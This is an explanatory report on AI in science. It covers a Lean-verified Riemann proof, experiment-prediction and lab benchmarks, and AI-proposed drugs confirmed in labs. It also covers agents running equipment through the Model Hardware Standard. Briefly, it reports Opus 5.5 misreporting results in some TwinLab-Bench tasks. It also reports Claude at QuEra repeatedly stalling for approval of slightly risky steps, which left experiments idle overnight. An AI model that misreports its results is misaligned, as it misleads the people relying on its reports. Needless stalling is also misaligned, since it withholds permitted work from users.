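The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within about a day of its release, although no one had read it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound.

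The volunteers also had to make sure that the code proved the right theorem. A computer can confirm that a proof matches a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians intend. Here the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

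Besides providing a reward for training, easy checking lets an agent make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. It also lets people or agents split a large problem into pieces, solve them separately and combine the solutions, confident that each is correct, as Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes.

Some answers are easy to check even without a formal proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them, and a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which multiplying any two rows entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. Finding such a table is far harder than checking one, which means testing 222,778 pairs of rows with about 150 million multiplications. An ordinary laptop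 can do that in about a second.

Physics has no equivalent of Lean for much of its work. Physics Supernova's reviewing tool is another language model that reads the solution. Qiu and colleagues point out that software can't yet reliably check the translation of a physical situation's description into formulas. An algebra checker would accept a flawless calculation of the wrong quantity. The Lean volunteers had to get a similar translation right for the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians can settle a definition once and reuse it, while a physicist has to choose a new description for almost every problem. In research, the description also has to match the world, and checking that usually requires a measurement.

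Easy checking is probably the main reason that AI advanced first in mathematics, but not the only one. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model could often write a good proof without that final check. AI has also struggled with some problems whose answers are easy to check. One example from Epoch AI's collection is finding elliptic curves of high rank, which are roughly equations of a certain kind whose solutions in fractions need many starting points to generate. The day before the Riemann proof appeared, Quanta Magazine reported that the race to find such curves was showing "AI's current limits".

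Mathematics also has the advantage of needing no equipment. Theoretical physics could help show whether this or easy checking better explains AI's progress in mathematics, since it needs no equipment either but is much harder to check by machine. If AI progresses equally fast there, checking matters less than it seems to, and other sciences may follow quickly until they need experiments. If theoretical physics lags for years, the sciences that rely on slow and expensive checks should lag further.

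### Ord's objection and Patel's reply

The philosopher Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that automating proof would leave the most important parts of mathematics untouched. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra in the last 40 years, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. For Ord, the most important parts include asking the right questions and opening new fields, such as probability theory or the geometry of curved spaces.

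Ord supports the point about questions by noting that more possible mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the important ones before the stars burned out if it worked through the whole list. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without generating all the bad ones, and Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do the same. There are no good tests of this skill, so developers also have no good reward for training it.

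A second calculation in the essay is less convincing because it measures length, not difficulty. In this calculation, a yes-or-no question lacks only one bit of information, its answer, so a theorem that takes 1,000 bits to write down was 999 bits complete when someone asked the question. But a pointless question of the same length also contains 999 bits, and finding the one missing bit for the Riemann hypothesis took mathematicians from 1859 to 2026.

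The results described above came after Ord's essay, which was published in August 2026, but they don't refute it. The astrophysicist Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people supplied both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Ord also allows that AI may soon learn to ask good questions, so the objection is about what AI has shown so far.

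The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, mostly accepts this but draws a different conclusion. Patel reasons that since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem "all without the ability to ask powerful questions", a great deal must be possible without that ability. Patel thinks this matters even more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things as well as settle conjectures, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works and are willing to use one that nobody can explain.

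Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew its central idea, attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might have been enough, and AI has plenty of both. The October proofs contain examples of borrowing between fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from Sauer's own papers in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

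Patel concedes more than necessary in saying that AI's progress has leaned toward tasks like finding counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count only 21% of the October results as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples account for about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The reply works well for AI research, where a developer can often test an idea by training a small model and measuring how good it is. Much physical research also starts with a known question. Periodic Labs already knows that it wants a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, and it doesn't need an AI that can invent a new field of physics to tell it that. Ord's objection is therefore weaker for this kind of research than for pure mathematics. But to check a proposed superconductor, someone has to make the material,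 cool it and measure its resistance. If an agent produces 4,000 candidates overnight, the laboratory still has to do this for each one.

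## Can agents design experiments and make discoveries?

A laboratory that receives 4,000 candidate superconductors can't make all of them. Someone has to choose which few to try, what to measure and what to conclude when a reading looks wrong. This experimental judgment is a different skill from solving exam problems, which contain all the information needed and little that is irrelevant. In a laboratory, the fact that would settle a question may be unknown until someone makes the right measurement, and a badly chosen measurement uses up time and material.

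An AI without this judgment would not meet von Maltzahn's definition of scientific superintelligence, but it could still be very useful to scientists who supply the judgment themselves.

### Predicting results

A scientist who could reliably predict the results of experiments would need to run far fewer of them. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 405 descriptions of experiments from physics, chemistry and biology papers and asked them to predict each outcome. They chose papers published after March 2025 so that the models would not have seen the results in training.

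The models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts in the relevant subfields about 20%. Two fifths of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%.

The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their answers to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered easiest to predict. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how they rated their confidence or the predictability of the result. The models did better on questions that the experts considered predictable, so they had some of the relevant knowledge, but their own ratings didn't reflect when they had it.

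For planning research, this difference matters more than the average score. An expert can skip experiments with predictable outcomes, while a model with the same average accuracy would often skip the wrong ones.

The newest models in the test, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, so current models may do better. The test format also makes a large difference. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models beat neuroscientists at picking the real version of a journal abstract from two. But recognising a real result is easier than producing one, and a scientist planning an experiment isn't given two outcomes to choose from, one of them true.

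The knowledge argument depends on AI being able to predict what will happen when someone intervenes in a physical system. SciPredict tests almost exactly this ability, and its results gave the argument little support as of late 2025.

### A stand-in for the laboratory

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tested more recent models on designing experiments. Of its 52 tasks, 49 come directly from real laboratory records, such as an open notebook or the raw files behind a paper. Wan and Zhu cut each record off at some point, give the agent what the laboratory had by then, including its provisional conclusions, and use what the laboratory or later researchers found afterwards as the hidden answer. In most tasks the agent has to decide which of the conclusions hold up. In others it has to find the cause of a failure or work out a procedure that achieves a research goal.

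The agent describes the experiment it wants in ordinary language, including the materials, settings and number of repeats. A second agent simulates the laboratory. If the laboratory has already made that measurement, the second agent looks up the recorded value. If not, it runs a small program, fitted to the same laboratory's data, that estimates results for similar settings. The second agent then returns the numbers in the format the instrument would use, with a realistic amount of noise for new samples.

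This works much better than asking a language model to simulate a laboratory from the task description alone. The language model's answers differed from the real record 41% of the time, compared with 2% for the stand-in agent. Wan and Zhu also hid some real measurements from three tasks and rebuilt the programs without them. The rebuilt programs had a median error of 0.74% for settings between recorded ones and 2.47% for settings outside the recorded range.

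Each experiment uses part of a budget, measured in units such as laboratory days. The budget is typically 1.6 times what the known solution needs, so an agent can make some mistakes but can't try everything. Scarce samples can't be reused. When the agent finishes, it writes a report, which another model marks against the hidden answer. A report that falls short on any core point scores zero.

| Model and reasoning effort | Physical sciences | Life sciences | Engineering | All tasks | Cost of all 52 tasks |
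|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 | 45.0 | $424 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.6 | 40.2 | $141 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high | 28.5 | 29.2 | 41.3 | 31.7 | $46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 22.2 | 29.3 | 48.1 | 30.9 | $93 |
| GPT-6-astra, high | 32.0 | 33.2 | 24.2 | 30.7 | $309 |
| GPT-6-luna, medium | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 5.4 | $2 |

Because of the zero rule, an average of 45.0 means that Fable 5.2 solved roughly 24 of the 52 tasks nearly perfectly and failed the rest. Its lead over Opus 5.5 could be due to chance, because most models attempted each task only once, and one model that attempted the full set three times had averages ranging from 15.9 to 21.9. The physical sciences were the weakest area for 12 of the 17 combinations of model and effort level, so success on physics exams has not carried over into especially good judgment in physics laboratories.

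The scores don't seem to come from memory, although the records are public. Opus 5.5 could not recall the conclusion of any source. When Wan and Zhu gave it no budget, it failed all 33 tasks that can't be solved from the files alone.

### The untested explanation

With its normal budget, Opus 5.5 failed 16 of those 33 tasks. In seven, it accepted an explanation without running an experiment that could have ruled it out. In four more, it settled on a procedure because of weak early results, and in one, it used up a scarce material too soon. In the remaining four, it misread or misreported its results.

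In one task, a laboratory measures glycogen, a stored sugar, in oyster tissue using a chemical reaction that produces more light when there is more glycogen. The agent receives the laboratory's data and draft conclusions. It has to decide which conclusions hold, repair the method with what is left of the reagent kit, and report corrected values for each oyster. The readings are about 30% too low because one step transfers a single microlitre of sample, about a fiftieth of a drop, and only about 70% of it arrives.

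Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause of the low readings. It then measured the samples again, found the readings were still low and attributed this to the calibration. But it never tested the one-microlitre transfer. A pipette can pass a check with water and still deliver too little of a tissue extract at such a small volume.

Repeating the measurement couldn't distinguish a short transfer from a bad calibration, because both would produce another low reading. A better test would be to dilute the sample tenfold and transfer ten microlitres. This should deliver the same amount of glycogen, and the larger volume is easier to transfer accurately. With a true value of 100, the reading should rise from 70 to about 100 if the transfer was short, and stay near 70 if the calibration was bad. If the transfer was short, a laboratory that only recalibrates will keep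 transferring too little.

Running out of experiments explains few of the failures. On the tasks where each experiment uses up part of a budget, Opus 5.5 failed 21 times, and it used at least 90% of its budget in only eight of those runs. Wan and Zhu repeated those eight runs with twice the budget, and Opus 5.5 solved two. Its successful runs used the whole budget much more often than its failed ones, which suggests that it tends to stop too early when it has the wrong answer.

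Good planning helped but didn't prevent every mistake. Opus 5.5 wrote a plan before each run and earned 87% of the available marks on decisions that the plan stated in full, compared with 62% on those it left out. It still lost marks on 11 fully planned decisions, and in nine of them it ran the experiment as planned but made a mistake in interpreting or reporting the result. In a task about cell respiration, for instance, it regrew one cell line twice, got low results both times and still called the line normal.

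### Is the laboratory the hard part?

In 19 of the 52 tasks, the files already contain the decisive data, so the agent could reach the answer by analysis alone. Opus 5.5 solved only about five of these, judging from its overall average, compared with 17 of the 33 tasks that need new experiments. If choosing experiments were the main difficulty, the 19 should have been easier. The two groups may differ in other ways, and many of the 19 involve difficult physics data. Still, the result suggests that agents have as much trouble judging evidence as deciding what evidence to collect.

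Agents also struggle in research that needs no laboratory. *NatureBench* (2026) takes 90 tasks from papers in Nature-family journals that reported a record result for a computational method, in fields such as protein biology and molecular design. An agent gets the data and the goal, but not the method or web access, and tries to match the paper's score. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and beat it by a clear margin on 17.8%. Choosing the wrong method was the most common cause of failure (45.1%), followed by too little computing (24.4%). Agents seldom misunderstood the task.

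It is impressive that a general-purpose agent older than Opus 5.5 beat the published record on 16 problems from leading journals. The agents rarely invented anything to do so. In 45.5% of the confirmed successes, they turned a scientific problem into a familiar kind of prediction problem and used standard machine learning. Human researchers also make progress by borrowing from neighbouring fields, so it would be unfair to dismiss these results. But this approach works only when a suitable method exists and the agent recognises that it fits.

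### What the expert score means

Wan and Zhu report an average of 97.8 for an "expert route", which they got by replaying a solution taken from the record after the answer was known. This score shows that the tasks are solvable and that the marking accepts a correct solution. The models look extremely weak beside it, but it doesn't measure how well a scientist would do with the same files, the same budget and no hindsight.

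Scientists who didn't know the answers would probably score far below 97.8. From about 375 sources, Wan and Zhu kept those that had a definite answer and whose key findings needed a specific diagnosis. In some of them, the problem had troubled the real laboratory. In one task, the agent runs bone preparation at a radiocarbon laboratory in 2002. It has to explain why bones in a blind test were dated too old after a new cleaning step, and decide what to do about 208 earlier dates. A typical specialist might well fail many tasks like this. The experts in SciPredict scored only about 20%, so people would not necessarily do well here. Without a human trial, we can't tell whether a score of 45.0 is below, near or above a good scientist's.

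The benchmark also leaves out physical work. An agent asks for a measurement and receives it, so it never handles the sample. This makes the scores a fairly clean measure of judgment, but they don't measure whether an agent could run the experiments it designs.

### Discoveries confirmed in laboratories

Two systems described in Nature in May 2026 have led to discoveries that people confirmed with real experiments. Google's Co-Scientist runs on Gemini 2.0, and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). These models are much weaker than the ones that fail most of the tasks in TwinLab-Bench. The two systems probably succeeded mainly because people supplied much of the judgment.

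*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and improve the best ones. For a test on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the researchers restricted the system to a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists selected five of its 30 best candidates for laboratory testing, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. The most potent, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a clinical trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment, and Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease.

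In a second test, Co-Scientist had to propose drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, without expert feedback. Experts chose three of its proposals, and one, a compound called KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while a non-leukaemia control line needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference. But the other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to halve the growth of either of the last two would more than halve the growth of the control cells.

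Four hits out of eight drugs is hard to interpret without knowing how drugs chosen in some other way would have done. In an article carried by Stuff, a computing dean at RMIT University points out that Google did not compare Co-Scientist with the specialised computer methods biologists have developed for this purpose. Experts also ranked its proposals against those of three ordinary models on 11 research problems. Its average rank was 2.36, while four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

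Co-Scientist also proposed three kinds of target for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small lumps of liver tissue grown from human cells. In another test, microbiologists asked the system how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. In two days, it gave as its first choice the explanation that the DNA uses tails from many different viruses, which the group had found experimentally but not yet published. This is probably the best evidence of good scientific reasoning in the paper, since the system could not have read the answer. However, the microbiologists already knew that the question was a good one and had an answer.

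Robin did more of the research cycle. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris. It proposed drugs that might do this, and people tested ten. Robin analysed the data, picked the best drug and asked for another experiment to find out how it worked. It then used the results of the first tests to propose a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. The whole project, including building Robin, took two and a half months.

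Sources disagree about how much Robin decided by itself. Rodriques and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had generated every hypothesis, chosen every experiment and done all the data analysis, and that people only carried out the physical work. The article in Stuff, which discusses the later Nature version, says that the scientists overrode several of the experiments Robin proposed and that its data analysis relied heavily on prompts written by people. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions from the same raw data.

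| Step | Co-Scientist (leukaemia drugs) | Robin (macular degeneration) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the disease | People | People |
| Proposing drugs | AI | AI |
| Choosing what to test | Oncologists, from the AI's shortlist | AI, though people overrode some proposals |
| Doing the experiments | People | People |
| Analysing the results | People | AI, with checks by people |
| Evidence that the drugs work | Effects on cell lines | Effects on retinal cells in culture |

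Both confirmations are real but preliminary. Most drugs that work on cells in a dish never become treatments. Gottweis and colleagues call their leukaemia experiments a "viability check". Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, reports that the Nature study also included tests on retinal cells grown from human stem cells, which model the eye better than an ordinary cell line does. Neither project had shown by then that its drugs help patients. Robin's makers told The Scientist (*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*) that their result was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo.

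Drug searches also tolerate mistakes much better than the tasks in TwinLab-Bench do. If a system proposes 30 drugs and one turns out to be useful, the project is a success and the other 29 cost little. An agent that diagnoses a faulty oyster assay has to reach the right explanation and knows that a wrong one spoils everything that depends on it. Agents are therefore likely to contribute first where experts can filter a long list of ideas and test several, as Google and FutureHouse did. (Google has since tried Gemini on real equipment, but people carried out all the experiments described here.)

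### How far behind, and is the gap closing?

Agents are clearly worse at experimental judgment than at solving set problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Physics Olympiad's theory exam without tools. In November 2026, after AI systems had solved famous research problems in mathematics, the best model tested on TwinLab-Bench failed more than half of the tasks. By this crude comparison, experimental judgment is more than a year behind problem-solving.

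The Olympiad gives partial credit, which exaggerates the difference somewhat. Under TwinLab-Bench's zero rule, Physics Supernova might have scored nothing on the problem about Cox's timepiece.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing, because TwinLab-Bench is a single snapshot, and SciPredict and NatureBench tested older models on different tasks. Some of the TwinLab-Bench results are encouraging for AI. Larger models did better, and raising the reasoning effort of Opus 5.5 from medium to high increased its average by nine points. Of the 33 tasks that need experiments, 28 were solved by at least one agent. A laboratory would still have to know which agent to believe, and most of the wrong reports that Wan and Zhu examined were plausible.

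Scores on these benchmarks will probably rise quickly. The gap with mathematics may close more slowly, because real experiments take a long time to produce results. Stand-in laboratories could help with training, since running the laboratory and the judge for all 52 tasks costs about $55. But the supply of such tasks is limited, because nearly every one requires detailed records from a real laboratory and an answer that people have already found.

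## How well do agents run laboratory equipment?

The agents in TwinLab-Bench requested measurements, and another program supplied the numbers. On real equipment, a person or machine has to move the sample, which can foam, evaporate or stick to surfaces. In the second half of 2026, several groups reported results from agents that ran real instruments. These ranged from a laser controller that almost never failed to a protein test in which the agent's retries made the problem worse.

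### From text to movement

A language model can only produce text. To operate a machine, it has to send that text to a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a device. Each laboratory machine tends to have its own programming interface, so specialists can take weeks or months to get a robotic arm and a plate reader to work together.

In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common design for drivers that let AI agents operate laboratory and factory machines. The standard began as a collaboration with Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia. An MHS driver gives the agent a few simple commands, such as "read", which fetches a value like the temperature of an incubator, and "write", which sets one.

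The agent also needs to know what kind of machine it is using. The owner adds notes in ordinary language about details that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robotic arm, which affects how to move it safely. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file listing what the machine can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The limits hold whatever the model decides, so a command to heat an incubator to 95 °C should fail if its limit is 70 °C.

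Models are often too slow to control a machine step by step, so an agent using MHS can also write a script that runs many commands without the model. Anthropic describes Claude adjusting a laser, checking a camera image to see where the beam had moved, and trying again. Claude then used what it had learned to write a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system with a stricter rule. The agent chooses from a list of commands that engineers have already reviewed, and it can't rewrite the code behind them during an experiment. Before a command reaches the machine, the software checks that the command exists and that every value is of the right type and within the allowed range.

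Laboratories could already connect instruments through older standards, such as SiLA 2, which dates from 2018. MHS differs mainly in describing each machine in a form meant for a language model to read, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, an article on the preview by the IT company noze. Anthropic had not published the specification by the end of August, so outsiders could not test how well the limits hold. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's partners, who chose what to report. They reported several failures, which makes the successes easier to believe.

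### Relocking a laser

The best-documented pilot comes from QuEra, a company whose quantum computers use lasers to control individual atoms. The lasers have to hold their frequency to roughly one part in a trillion, and vibration or a change in temperature can knock them off it. A laser can then settle at a nearby wrong frequency and still look stable. To recover it, an expert has to push a coarse control far enough to reach the right range, ease off in time, and check the result against an absolute wavelength reference. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) puts the recovery at 5 to 10 minutes, plus a drive to the laboratory if the problem occurs at night.

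QuEra already had a script for the job. According to noze, it worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. If the attempts were independent, rerunning it until it worked would have taken about 260 seconds on average, hardly faster than a quick expert.

The company gave Claude the same problem on a test bench with about $700,000 of equipment. Four copies of Claude worked in a cycle that ran hundreds of times overnight. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to change next. The old script had gone through the same steps every time, as a person would, while the new one reads the instruments first and adjusts only the controls that need it.

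For the final test, QuEra disturbed the laser in seven ways, such as blocking the beam or vibrating the equipment, and ran 100 trials of each. The script received no information about what had gone wrong. It recovered the correct frequency in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%), taking between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds for easier faults and up to about 14 seconds for the worst ones. A problem with the test bench caused all five failures, and the script never falsely reported success.

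The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency by itself 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered it every time. This is encouraging because nobody had chosen those faults. But a system that fails 3% of the time would still have a 27% chance of recovering the laser all 43 times.

The 99.3% figure is for a finished script that runs without AI. It is good evidence that an agent can write control software when it has a machine to practise on, but not that an agent could control the laser live. QuEra's second task came closer to live control. The agent adjusted 12 interdependent settings over about 12,500 evaluations, measuring the noise after each change. Noise fell to a fifth of its earlier level. The laser had been losing its lock 1.6 times an hour. At that rate it would have lost lock about 30 times in a 19-hour test, but with the new settings it did not lose lock at all.

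A specialist then retuned the same laser without seeing the agent's settings, and QuEra compared the two sets of settings on an instrument the agent had not been able to use. They were equally good across most of the frequency range, but near 220 kilohertz the specialist's settings added noise that the usual instruments don't show. The agent's settings almost eliminated this noise.

Lasers probably suit agents because, as in mathematics, attempts can be checked quickly and reliably. The instruments show within seconds whether the laser is at the right frequency. A failed attempt uses up no sample, so the agent can try again. Few experiments in chemistry or biology are like this. If an agent had to run an eight-hour reaction 12,500 times, one after another, it would take more than 11 years.

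Claude still couldn't diagnose faults in the hardware itself. It often stopped to wait for approval of steps it judged slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. More than once, QuEra's laser engineer stopped Claude from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't.

It is unclear how much work the agent saved, because the partners' accounts differ on how long specialists spent on the old script. QuEra (2026) wrote in a press release that four specialists had spent two to three weeks on it. Anthropic's announcement says several months, as the blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out.

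### Working with liquids

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS for dose-response experiments, which measure how an effect changes with the amount of a substance. A robot dilutes the sample step by step, a plate reader measures each dilution, and software fits a curve to the results. The machines ran on three computers with incompatible interfaces, and the plate reader's software could only be operated by clicking buttons on a screen. Writing the drivers and connecting everything took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor system.

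In the first run, the signal stopped rising at high concentrations and the curve fit the data poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, and reran the experiment. The second fit was good, and the agent accepted it with no human input. Anthropic reports that the experiments ran about three times faster than before.

This was a real closed loop, though a simple one. The team had designed the workflow so that the agent could judge the fit and change the range, and a coloured dye stood in for a drug. A scientist would probably have done the same thing without much thought, but the agent saved them from having to wait by the machine.

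The team also tested whether the system would stop when it met each of six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, a device that didn't respond and an active emergency stop. It stopped in all six cases before anything moved. This is a small sample, since a system that missed 30% of faults would still have a 12% chance of catching six chosen at random. The test also covered only faults that a camera or a status message can reveal before the run starts.

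At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude used a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to automate a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample. Problems arose during the run, though Claude started well. It settled on pipetting speeds of about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution, which Genentech's experts considered reasonable, and it recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

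Bubbles in the protein solution caused an error. Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to tell it that the foam was a physical failure, not a software bug, and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of a set of reusable instructions.

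Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says that base models lack tacit knowledge, the craft that scientists build up through years of practice. That may not fully explain this case. Claude's training text very likely included descriptions of foaming protein solutions, but in the laboratory Claude received only an error code, which it treated as a software problem. A camera pointed at the well might have helped as much as years of practice.

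Another partner, Tetsuwan Scientific, did have a camera, which detected bubbles in a tube of reagents. Anthropic's announcement describes the agent finding a centrifuge on the network and sending it commands. But *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that in Tetsuwan's own account, the system messaged a person, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and later back.

### Knowing what the experiment made

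A laboratory's equipment can run smoothly while its results are misinterpreted. Tetsuwan measured 9,143 doses of liquid to learn how precisely its robots pipette, and found that about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. There was a much larger dispute over how to interpret results from the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic powders.

In November 2023, a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in Nature that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software selected the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software analyzed the X-ray diffraction patterns to determine what had formed. If a recipe failed, the system selected another.

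Early in 2024, chemists including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reviewed the published products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that many of the claimed structures fitted the X-ray patterns badly. They thought about two thirds of the successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the targets. Two metals might occupy separate, regular positions in a predicted crystal but share the same positions at random in the real powder. Both versions contain the same elements in the same proportions, and a poor analysis can confuse them.

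Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. The two sides never agreed on how much the A-Lab had achieved, but they did agree on its weak point. The robots had worked for 17 days. The failure was in deciding what they had made, and in a closed loop a mistake there also affects which experiments come next. (Periodic Labs chose this same task, reading diffraction patterns, for its first model.)

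Google reports its recent work on materials more cautiously. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected an extended version of Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor in which hot gases react to form a thin solid layer on a surface. They wanted to make an MXene, a type of layered material, without the hazardous etching that chemists normally use. They produced a layered material that resembles the target in important ways, but they write that confirming its atomic structure will take more experiments. People gave 25 rounds of feedback during the work, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, which summarises a report by The Decoder.

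The team also grew single-layer sheets of three semiconductors, molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, each on the first attempt. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that spends longer on reasoning, adapted the recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, which had previously taken days.

These are three of the most heavily studied two-dimensional materials, and chemists have published many recipes for them. The agent adjusted known chemistry to a particular reactor, which is useful because published recipes often fail at this step. TechFeed reports that people still loaded the samples by hand, and that crystals made in the fast mode were smaller and less even than those from an optimised recipe. Samuel Schmidgall, the lead author, doesn't know whether the recipes would work in another laboratory.

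### Agents that set up the laboratory

In the pilots so far, people had installed and arranged the machines. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, tried to hand some of this preparation to the agents. Their system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, starts with a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory, and access to each machine's programming interface. It uses these to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory. It then works out what it can't yet do, practises those tasks in the twin and, with the user's approval, attempts them with the real robots.

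The main test was to make cadmium sulfide quantum dots, which are tiny crystals that glow. The system sent 236 commands to a pipetting robot, which filled a 96-well plate to try 48 combinations of ingredients and acidity. A robotic arm then took the plate through 19 stages. It carried the plate to a sealing machine, put it down to change its grip, and placed it in a reader that kept it at 60 °C for eight hours and measured the light. The most alkaline wells glowed brightest. People had mixed the starting solutions, filled the plate that the robot drew from, and approved the plan.

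One completed run shows that the 19-stage sequence can work, but not how reliably. Small error rates compound over that many stages, so each stage would need to succeed about 99.4% of the time for the whole sequence to work nine times out of ten.

A harder physical task was loading a plate into an instrument for analysing chemical mixtures that was designed for human hands. The arm had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer without forcing it, work out how far the drawer had opened and lower the plate into a holder with less than a millimetre to spare. Cameras alone were not precise enough for the laboratory's fine insertion work, and the system succeeded only after it could also use force sensors. In another test, the system found that a vial had nothing to hold it upright, so it designed and printed a plastic holder and installed it with a robotic arm.

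As at QuEra, the agent's step-by-step reasoning was too slow for the actual chemistry, so the system turns each successful procedure into a script and brings the agent back only if something unexpected happens.

Bai and colleagues describe a system that can start from an empty room, but their physical tests all began with robots and instruments in place. The wheeled robot that carried samples between workstations and the one that took a lift to an instrument on another floor were only simulated. In the real laboratory, some machines failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell that anything was wrong. In one case a person had to tell it how deep a needle should go. Sometimes the agents kept disagreeing with each other until a person intervened.

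### Trying an agent on a new task

A laboratory choosing an agent will usually test a few versions on familiar tasks and pick the best. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification*, Johnson and Abshire (2026), who both work at the microscope maker Zeiss, examined whether this works. They ran 105 versions of an agent system for an X-ray microscope, varying the language model, the number of agents and the documents the system could look up. The 53 tests ranged from a single movement to a complete scan.

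A statistical model was then trained to predict which runs would succeed. Given one successful run and one failed run, it could tell them apart about 78% of the time when it already had data on those tests. On tests it had never seen, this fell to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on familiar tests came mostly from learning which tests were easy. So the version that does best on a benchmark may not be the best one for a new task.

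The agents could also complete new tasks. Johnson and Abshire kept five tasks out of the original tests, and in successful runs the agent completed them on the real microscope. It centred a 29-millimetre plastic cube, measured it, chose an exposure, scanned the cube and counted the defects inside. Counting defects was the least reliable step because the agent had to write new image-analysis code each time. Moving the microscope was more reliable because the agent used tested tools with the instrument's calibration built in. The selected agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and newer models may well write better analysis code.

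### The people and the preparation

Staff in these laboratories do less pipetting and programming than they used to, but they still supply the materials, fix the hardware and notice when a liquid is foaming. They also decide how much the agent may do alone. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a DNA-copying reaction and asks a researcher whether to stop it, while the agent at Carnegie Mellon could throw away a plate without asking. Both laboratories use MHS, so the difference comes from the people who set up the work.

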